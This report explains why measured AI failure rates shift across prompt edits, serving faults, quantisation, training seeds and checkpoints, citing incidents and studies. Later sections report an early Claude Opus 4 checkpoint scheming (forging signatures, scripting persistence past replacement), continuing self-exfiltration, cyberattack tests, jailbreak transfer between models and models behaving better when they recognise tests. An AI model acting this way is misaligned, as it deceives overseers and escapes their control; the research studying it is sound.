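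After a repair, the developer should therefore repeat the old tests and also test requests that resemble the new training data. This is harder when the data are varied, as they usually are in a large update, because nobody can list every topic or format that might act as a trigger. Suppose 1% of the requests to a service contain such a trigger, and 0.41% of those draw harmful answers, the rate that remained in GPT-4o. This cause alone would produce about 4 harmful answers per 100,000 requests. A test of 3,000 typical requests would have about an 88% chance of producing no such answers, while a service with a million requests a day would give about 40 of them daily.

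## Changing the system prompt or the serving software while the weights stay fixed

A developer can change how often a model fails without retraining it. The weights determine the probability of each response given the system prompt and the user's request, so editing one line of the system prompt can change the distribution of responses to every request. For example, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt to limit sycophancy before rolling the model back.

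Because users share the system prompt, a bad edit causes failures for many of them in the same few hours. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day with a failure rate of 1 in a million, and one prompt edit in a hundred raises that rate a thousandfold. After 99 of every 100 edits, the service averages one failure a day. After the remaining edit, it averages 1,000 a day until somebody notices. The average over many edits is about 11 failures a day, but very few days have close to that number.

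### Two bad updates to Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025 xAI traced two public incidents to Grok's instructions.

The first incident began on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, when someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, according to xAI's statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The article reports that for a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that X users spotted the problem and that Grok appeared to work normally the next day. xAI did not disclose the wording of the change.

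The edit to Grok's prompt bypassed xAI's review process, so a test within that process could not have caught it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI then promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss.

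The second incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI made an authorized update to software upstream of the bot. The update brought back a set of old instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without prompting. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company noticed the responses on the morning of 8 July, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. In its first statement, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI credited X users with helping it find the problem quickly.

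To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each part does. These pointed to three instructions: to be blunt and not fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. A reviewer could easily have approved the instruction about tone, because matching the tone of a polite thread does no harm.

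xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Excerpts in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) show that it edited the prompt on 12 July and again on 15 July. A failure rate measured after the first repair would therefore have described a version that xAI replaced three days later.

### Experiments that change only the instructions

xAI did not publish failure rates for either incident, but researchers have measured what a single added sentence can do. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, tested 17 models on 100 written scenarios in which the model had already taken three harmful actions, such as buying a leaked exam. It then had to choose between two safe and two unsafe next steps. One system prompt was neutral. The other added a sentence telling the model to stay consistent with the strategy in the prior history.

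| Model | Unsafe choices, neutral prompt | Unsafe choices, one sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |

By the rule of three, no failures in 100 trials gives an upper bound of 3%. After the edit, Sonnet 4.6's failure rate was about 33 times that bound. The smallest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the table changed far less than the larger models from the same companies, which is a reason not to apply an estimate of a prompt's effect on a small model to a larger one.

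When the earlier actions were safe, the added sentence was almost harmless, and 16 of the 17 models chose an unsafe step at most 7% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose an unsafe step at most 3% of the time after one unsafe action, but 76% of the time after two. A developer who added such a sentence to keep an agent on task, and then tested the agent only on ordinary histories, would probably have seen nothing wrong. The scenarios were artificial, and the models' step-by-step reasoning was switched off where possible, so 98% is not a failure rate for agents in real use.

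Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found smaller effects from broader instructions in a much larger experiment, reported in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote system prompts around eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests, each at three levels of detail and in three wordings. For the refusal analysis, they tested ten open models on 850 safe and unsafe requests under these prompts. They tested three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, on only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost.

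A model can refuse more unsafe requests because it has become better at telling them from safe ones, or because it has become readier to refuse everything. To separate the two, Gupta and Tanwisuth used signal detection theory. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, then

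d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [ z(H) + z(F) ]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to refuse. The prompts mainly changed c. It averaged 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. At a typical d′ of 2.37, this difference means that a model fails to refuse 26% of unsafe requests instead of 19%, and refuses 4% of safe requests instead of 7%. (Some of the unrefused requests got a clarifying question or a safe alternative instead of a harmful answer.)

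The same change in c could increase the rate of a rare failure by a larger factor. It multiplies a rate of 19% by 1.4, but if the bell curves remained accurate far out in the tail, it would multiply a rate of 1 in a million by 3.4. A test with 850 requests cannot show whether they are accurate that far out.

Instructions meant to improve safety can also backfire. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that a system prompt written for safer refusals reduced compliance with harmful requests framed as logical appeals from 59.3% to 46.2%. But when *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) added a safety prompt to 13 models that use outside tools, the effect varied across 20 types of attack. One type became 9.4% more successful; nine models did worse against it and two did better.

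A safety instruction added to the system prompt can alter any response, whereas a filter that only blocks responses leaves the rest unchanged. To argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, a developer who adds such an instruction needs evidence that no important kind of failure has become more common.

Some prompt changes seem to make little difference. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models misuse what they remember about a user, compared general-purpose prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found no systematic change in failure rates. But the comparison used only 50 samples. At a failure rate near 50%, that gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the comparison could have missed moderate effects.

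### Edits that change only the wording

All of these experiments changed what the system prompt asked for. There is less evidence on edits that only rephrase the instruction. Gupta and Tanwisuth combined their three wordings in the main analysis, so their averages do not show how much the wording mattered.

Related experiments suggest that wording can greatly affect a model's failure rate. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that changing the punctuation and spacing at the start of a reply raised one small model's rate of harmful responses from below 1% to above 40%. That model had not gone through post-training, and the experiment changed the reply instead of the system prompt, so the result may not apply to changes in a finished assistant's system prompt.

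*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions given to a judge model. The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across those versions. Rewording alone, with the structure and framing held fixed, produced an average swing of 10.8 points across the models studied. A developer who tidies up the judge's instructions along with the system prompt could easily mistake the effect of the new judge instructions for an effect of the new system prompt.

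*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a software change added two line breaks around the section of the input that describes the available tools for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Engineers concluded that this did not affect performance. They also tested two months of changes to the Codex prompt and found that none had contributed to the decline users were reporting.

### A fiftyfold rise in 2% of the traffic

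A bank's assistant sends money to the wrong account in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. The bank adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to complete tasks without asking unnecessary questions. For 98% of conversations, the line changes nothing. For the 2% in which a customer pays someone new, the assistant stops confirming the account details, and failures become 50 times as common. If the old rate was the same for both groups, the new overall rate, as a multiple of the old one, is

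0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.98

The edit has roughly doubled the overall failure rate, to about 2 in 100,000. A test of 3,000 typical conversations would have had a 97% chance of showing no failures before the edit, and now has a 94% chance. In a million typical conversations, the bank would expect about 20 failures instead of 10. Even then, if it flagged a change at 16 or more failures, it would catch this one only about 83% of the time.

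If the bank instead tests only payments to new people, where the failure rate is now 1 in 2,000, a test of 3,000 conversations has a 78% chance of showing at least one failure, compared with 3% before the edit. This only works if the bank correctly guesses which conversations the new line affects. For a customer paying someone new, the risk is 50 times higher than before the edit, far more than the doubled average suggests.

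### A prompt edit that passed weeks of testing

Anthropic made a similar edit to Claude Code, its coding agent, on 16 April 2026. To shorten responses, it told the model to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools and at most 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained about quality, the company removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

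The complaints began before this edit, because two earlier changes had also reduced quality. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. In its tests, the change had lowered intelligence only slightly, but users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

The other change, on 26 March, was supposed to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it went on clearing reasoning at every later turn, so the model lost its record of why it had done things. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. An unrelated change to the display also hid it in most command-line sessions. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching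 first towards editing first.

None of these three changes affected Anthropic's API. An outside evaluator who repeated an API test throughout March and April would have found no change, even though Claude Code users were getting worse results. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

The gap between an app and an API can be much wider than 3%. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Grok 4's average on the web rose from 33 to 71 within about two weeks in autumn 2025, with no documented version change, while its API average stayed at about 25. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API and 5.5 on the web, where 13 of 15 answers were 0. Scarso and colleagues tested only one such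 claim and could not establish the cause, but the API results would still have been a very poor guide to what web users saw.

### Faults in routing and sampling

Serving software can change a model's responses even when the prompt stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September of that year.

| Fault | Effect | Extent |
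|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Output corruption | Unlikely tokens sometimes got a high probability, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, for up to nine days |
| Token selection | A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable next token | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

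The routing fault grew because Anthropic made a routine change to how it balanced traffic between servers. The company reported lower quality but gave no rates of harmful responses. By the bank's arithmetic, if failures were 50 times as common on the wrong servers, the overall failure rate would have been 1.4 times normal when 0.8% of requests went there and 8.8 times normal at 16%.

The fault also affected users and platforms unevenly. A user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too. About 30% of those who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. But on Google Cloud the fault affected fewer than 1 in 250,000 requests, so someone testing the model there would almost certainly have missed it.

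A fault in token selection could be especially serious for rare failures. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request once in a million times and otherwise begins its answer with a refusal. If the serving software drops the most probable token for 1 request in 10,000, and the only alternative is the start of a compliant answer, the failure rate rises about a hundredfold even though the weights haven't changed. This is a worst case, because the next most probable token will often begin another refusal.

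Anthropic's checks before release, which included benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials on a small group of users, missed all three faults. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage from the tests, and the symptoms differed between platforms. User complaints began in early August, but they looked like ordinary variation until late in the month. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users.

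OpenAI's investigation of Codex in October 2025 found smaller problems. A bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose, sometimes made Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer, affecting less than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI also removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse. Tibo reports no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, so we can't conclude from user complaints alone that a version has become much worse.

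### Lower precision

Besides quantising the weights, providers can lower the precision of the cache, where the serving software keeps intermediate results for text the model has already processed. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured the effect on 320 harmful requests. DeepSeek-7B refused 51.9% of them at normal precision and 49.7% with a 4-bit cache. With the 4-bit cache, 13.3% of the original refusals turned into compliance, but new refusals of other requests offset most of these, so the overall rate fell only slightly. For Gemma-2-9B, only 0.4% of refusals turned into compliance at 4 bits.

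How well a model keeps its accuracy at lower precision is a poor predictor of whether it will keep refusing harmful requests. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B lost less accuracy on medical questions than the other models, only 1.7% on one test at 4 bits. But its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%.

One explanation is that rounding gives every decision a small, nearly random push, which changes only the decisions that were already close. *QuantiBias* (2026) uses this idea to explain why refusals of openly harmful requests persisted at lower precision in its tests while bias in open-ended answers got worse. But random noise seems to be only part of the explanation. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), Razan and Shivam found that real 4-bit rounding overturned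 more refusals than a noise model predicted, and that these were the chat model's weakest refusals. To check whether an old estimate still holds at lower precision, a developer should therefore start with the requests that the model only just refuses.

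## Training the same model twice: variation between random seeds

Training a model again produces different weights, even if the developer keeps the data, training recipe, system prompt and serving software the same. Often the only planned difference between the two runs is the random seed. The second model is a new version, but since nobody meant to change its behaviour, this looks like the easiest case for reusing the earlier failure-rate estimate.

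### What the seeds control

Three random seeds matter. The pretraining seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The post-training seed fixes the order of the post-training examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added weights. The sampling seed fixes the random draws used to generate a response.

Fixing every random seed still doesn't make the results exactly repeatable. Computer chips round off after each addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order in which they add the numbers, and that order can vary from run to run. These differences are tiny, but they can grow during training because each step builds on the one before. They can also change one token in a response, which can change everything after it.

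In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to measure how often refusals depend on the sampling seed. He used five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, the label changed with the seed for between 12.6% and 23.6% of the requests, depending on the model. It still changed for 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference.

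Some of those changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer all five times to 154 of the requests, but the judge labelled the identical answers differently for 9 of those requests.

The failure rate already averages over sampling seeds, so differences between answers sampled with different seeds are variation within one version. They can still look like a difference between two versions if a tester takes only one answer per request from each. For Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 90.3% of the time.

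### Equal scores, different answers

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. They compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. Nothing in the process favours one of these models over another, so arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which one it produces.

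In one study, researchers trained models for medical imaging, language and other tasks, varying only choices such as the random seed, then stress-tested behaviour that the ordinary test did not cover. Models with equivalent ordinary scores often behaved differently on the stress tests. Rates of rare failures could also differ between such models.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied the same problem in language models. They compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy. Both were at the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in their training error, which a developer would probably notice.

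In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned five copies of an older language model and tested them on a set of yes-or-no questions. The copies averaged 85% correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 percentage points. But two copies disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average, so the second copy correctly answered about one in six of the questions that the first got wrong.

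### Which jailbreaks work on 150 similar models

None of those models had learned to refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two runs of the same training produce models with the same weaknesses. They used an existing collection of 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 data recipes, which differed in their source text and in how it was filtered and mixed. Each recipe had three base models that differed only in pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues gave every base model the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models.

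They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a judge model marked which answers were refusals. This gave each model a profile of 3,212 non-refusal rates. To compare two models, they calculated the correlation between the profiles and corrected it for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What two models share | Correlation of profiles | Prompts that nearly always work on one and also on the other | Success of one model's worst prompts on the other |
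|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

"Nearly always" means at least 90% of the time. The last column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model. It shows their success rate on the other model divided by their success rate on the first.

Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes. The drop from a new pretraining seed also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and when the researchers replaced the safety data.

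All the correlations are fairly high because nearly every model refuses the plainest requests and complies with those wrapped in the strongest attack templates, the text an attacker puts around a harmful request. When Chang and colleagues removed the general effects of the template and the request for a subset of the prompts, the gap in correlation between models that shared a pretraining run and models that shared only data grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

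Based on these results, a developer who pretrains a model again has some reason to reuse old attacks, because the worst prompts still worked about 93% as often. But the old ranking of attacks is much less useful. The most effective of 91 templates remained the most effective in 67% of pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining seed. A developer who blocked only the old model's most effective template would therefore usually leave the new model's most effective one unblocked.

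### Why the average behaves differently

The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse on average, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

This does not contradict the correlations, which don't depend on a model's average failure rate. Suppose one model fails to refuse four prompts at rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. A second run on the same data has rates of 30%, 10%, 70% and 50%. Both average 40%, but their profiles correlate at only 0.6. A model trained on other data has rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Its profile correlates perfectly with the first model's, but its average is 50%. In the real experiment, a new pretraining run raised the rate for some prompts and lowered it for others, and much of this cancelled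 out over thousands of prompts.

An average failure rate may therefore carry over better than a list of the requests that cause failures. This advantage is smaller when failures are rare, because the average then depends on a few kinds of request and fewer differences between seeds can cancel out.

### Repeating a run with its own seed

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. After post-training, the models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data and far below the 0.985 for models that shared a base model.

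Other runs kept only the starting weights or only the data order the same, and neither made the resulting models measurably more alike. Small differences in how the chips round and add numbers seem to be enough to produce a model with different weaknesses. A developer who records the seed but deletes the weights therefore cannot recreate the model that was tested.

The correlation of 0.984 is encouraging because many updates to a deployed model start from its existing weights. But the models in each of those pairs were trained on the same examples, only in a different order. An update with new examples can change a model's behavior much more, as the side effects of fine-tuning show.

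The numbers also warrant caution because the largest models had only 1 billion parameters and the judge often mistook refusals for compliance. The judge put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which an audit lowered to 27.8%. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves, the gap between sharing a pretraining run and sharing only the data remained, but it was smaller than with the judge's labels (0.156 instead of 0.203).

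Some evidence from larger models is consistent with this. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on each other's instruction data, using three seeds. They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. The biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data, and the seed added a small amount of variation. But the two pretrained models also differed in design and data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the training run.

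### Fine-tuning five times on the same data

A customer's fine-tuned models can vary noticeably even when the base model stays the same. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of ordinary instructions, each time with five seeds. They scored every model by the share of 440 unsafe requests that it fulfilled.

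Fine-tuning raised this score substantially in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes over one of the collections, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Two customers with the same data and settings but different seeds could therefore get models that refused 27% and 18% of the unsafe requests.

Some of that spread is sampling noise, because each test at this temperature took one random answer per request. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the test on fixed models, they got different scores each time, and the scores varied more after fine-tuning than before. The spread is still large enough to reverse a comparison when the difference is small. Llama's average score was higher at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but a researcher who had trained only one copy might have found the opposite.

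### Equal before an update, different after it

Two models can also match on every test and then respond differently to the same further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six branches of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters. They trained each branch on a different kind of text for 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the training so far, so the branches differed in more than their random seed.

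All six branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards, their scores for refusals, instruction following and general ability were within about one percentage point of each other. Lu and colleagues then trained them all on the same pairs of better and worse answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the branch trained on ordinary web text just before fine-tuning, and by 24.0 points in the branch trained on text about safety at that stage. The standard deviation of each drop across three seeds was below one point, so variation between seeds does not explain the gap. When they used reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task instead, the drops were 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively.

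A developer who measures how an update affects one checkpoint therefore can't safely assume it will affect another the same way, even if the two had equal scores before the update.

The effect may be small in full-length training. The safety text protected refusals by 9.1 points when it made up about 1% of the earlier training, by 3.0 points at about 0.1%, and by roughly 0.5 points at about 0.01%. The 3.0-point figure is too noisy to distinguish from zero. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the branch with safety text also refused more harmless requests. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were.

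### From this run to the next

A confidence interval for one model's failure rate is usually much too narrow to use as a forecast for the next model. Suppose a developer trains a model like those of Chang and colleagues, samples 20 answers to each of 3,212 prompts, and finds that the model fails to refuse in 50% of the 64,240 answers. The 95% confidence interval for this model's average on these prompts extends at most 0.4 percentage points either way.

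But Chang and colleagues found that a single model's average estimates the average for its training recipe with a standard error of 3.44 points. The old model and the next one both vary by this much, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.44, or about 4.9 points. The 95% interval for the next model is therefore plus or minus 9.5 points, more than 20 times as wide. More testing of the old model could not make it much narrower.

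This calculation treats the spread between runs as known. More often, a developer has to estimate it from a few runs. If n runs have an average score of m and a standard deviation of s, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average of all such runs is

m ± t · s / √n

The 95% prediction interval, which should contain the score of the next single run, is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is large when n is small because s is then a poor estimate of the true spread. The 1 under the square root accounts for the next run's own variation, which does not shrink as the developer does more runs.

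| Runs so far | Interval for the long-run average | Interval for the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.5 s | ± 5.0 s |
| 5 | ± 1.2 s | ± 3.0 s |
| 10 | ± 0.7 s | ± 2.4 s |
| 30 | ± 0.4 s | ± 2.1 s |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. In the formula, the average is 73.8, s is 4.4, and t for three runs is 4.30. The confidence interval for the long-run average is 63 to 85, and the prediction interval for the next run is 52 to 96.

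The intervals are so wide because three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true standard deviation. The 7.7-point gap between their best and worst runs was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the recipe. They lacked the resources for the roughly 11 runs of each version needed to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, or the roughly 40 needed to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

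These formulas assume that scores follow a bell curve, and the scores from the three runs don't look much like one. Two are almost equal and one is far lower, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret as an occasional bad run. The rate at which the models failed to answer in the requested format varied even more, at 10%, 41% and 3%, but all three were equally consistent in reasoning in Greek. How much one behaviour varies between runs is therefore a poor guide to how much another varies.

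### Rare failures and the largest models

For a rare failure, a prediction interval on the ordinary scale could include negative rates, so ratios work better. Suppose a typical run's failure rate is about three times higher or lower than the median (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the base-10 logarithm), and a developer has measured the predecessor's rate as exactly 1 in a million. The 95% interval for another run would then be about 1 in 24 million to 1 in 41,000. The developer would have to multiply the old estimate by about 24 to use it as an upper bound for the new run.

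The threefold spread is invented, because none of these experiments measured how much the rate of such rare failures varies between runs. Chang, Fraser and their colleagues counted failures that occurred in a large share of responses. At a failure rate of 1 in a million, plain sampling would take about 10 million responses per run to find about ten failures, or 100 million responses for ten runs. Importance sampling could reduce this number.

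A small sample of training runs could also miss the most dangerous ones. If one run in 20 had a much higher rate of some dangerous failure, there would be an 86% chance that a sample of three runs included none of them.

For the largest models, the compute needed for training is an even greater obstacle. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained a model with 7 billion parameters ten times, at about 15,000 GPU-hours per run. A developer who pretrains a frontier model only once has no second run to compare it with. Results from small models don't yet support an estimate for models hundreds of times larger, because the drop in correlation from a new pretraining seed showed no clear trend with size. It was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion.

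## Testing one checkpoint and releasing another

A single training run produces many versions of a model, because each saved checkpoint is a version. Outside experts may need weeks to set up realistic scenarios, run them many times and read the transcripts. Training usually continues during those weeks, and the developer also works on the problems the testers report. If testing began only after training had finished, the results would come too late to affect training. Outside testers therefore often get an earlier checkpoint than the one customers use.

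A model can change a lot between the checkpoint that is tested and the one that is released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its testing report for Claude Opus 4, describes tests on many checkpoints ("snapshots"). The earliest were often incoherent and played characters with undesirable goals. Early release candidates readily followed system prompts that asked for things like planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic made several rounds of fixes, including restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out of training, and concluded that the final model was about as cautious with such prompts as previous Claude models.

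Some other behaviour hardly changed. When a prompt told Opus 4 that it had already copied itself from Anthropic's servers without permission, the model usually continued the escape. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, and Anthropic added specific fixes only very late, so the final model still largely behaved this way. Failure rates measured on an early checkpoint could therefore have been much too high for harmful system prompts but nearly right for escape attempts.

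### The early version of Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined one of the early checkpoints for scheming (secretly working against the intentions of the people in charge). Its tests put the model in an artificial workplace, give it a goal such as promoting renewable energy, and let it discover that deception would help. In the most extreme transcript, the checkpoint forged a legal commitment with fake signatures and wrote scripts to keep its preferred policy in force after its replacement. The scripts would probably have failed, but the checkpoint schemed so often in the tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally.

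When Anthropic published this advice in the system card, it had no results from the same tests on the final model. It argued that the scheming came largely from the early checkpoint's obedience to harmful system prompts, which Anthropic had since reduced. It believed, based on similar scenarios of its own, that the final model would behave roughly like other deployed models.

Apollo Research later ran its tests on the released model. Its paper *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares the two checkpoints on seven tasks.

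| What the prompt contained | Tasks with less scheming after release | Tasks with more | Scheming rate over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal, and an instruction that nothing else matters | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
| A goal without that instruction, or no goal | 5 | 1 | About half |

Anthropic was therefore partly right. Without an instruction to pursue its goal at any cost, the released model schemed much less than the early checkpoint, though still more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. But the model showed no significant improvement when the prompt included such an instruction, as Anthropic had pointed out most of Apollo's original tests did. A developer who knew only that the fixes had worked on harmful system prompts could easily have expected a larger effect.

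Apollo Research advised against deploying a checkpoint that Anthropic never released. It remains unsure whether the advice was too cautious, because it did not know how Anthropic had trained the checkpoint or what safeguards the company would add. It now thinks it should have recommended further safety training before any deployment.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The scheming tests produced enough data to show that one rate had roughly halved. But when each attempt takes a lot of computation, testers may have too few results to tell whether two checkpoints differ.

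The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. An attack on one network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

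The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the 9 successes would be divided at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 42 attempts with each checkpoint, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

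Other results suggest that the newer checkpoint really was stronger. In 3 of 10 attempts, it finished a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never finished. This is also weak evidence on its own, since p would be about 0.21 if the earlier checkpoint had failed ten times. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put the newer checkpoint around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. It describes the earlier checkpoint as very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was only two or three months ahead. The benchmarks include AISI's simulated attacks, so Epoch AI's estimate is not fully independent of AISI's results, but it uses far more data than ten attempts.

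Confusion between the two checkpoints also affected public debate about the model. According to Epoch AI, several published results came from the early checkpoint, which led some people to claim that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partner companies had received the stronger checkpoint on 7 April.

These results measure a capability, because AISI directed the model to attack and gave it network access. They do not show how often either checkpoint would attack a network when nobody asked it to. That failure rate could stay the same while the damage from each failure grows.

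### When a model recognises the test

Even with plenty of data, a comparison can mislead if one checkpoint is better than the other at telling that it is in a test. Suppose a model recognises a test with probability a and then always behaves well. Otherwise it fails at the rate f, which is also its failure rate in real use. The test will measure a failure rate of

m = (1 − a) · f

Suppose f is 10% at both checkpoints, but further training raises a from 5% to 40%. The measured rate falls from 9.5% to 6%, so the later checkpoint looks safer even though it fails just as often in real use. If f had also risen to 15%, the measured rate would have been 9%, and the later checkpoint would still have looked slightly safer.

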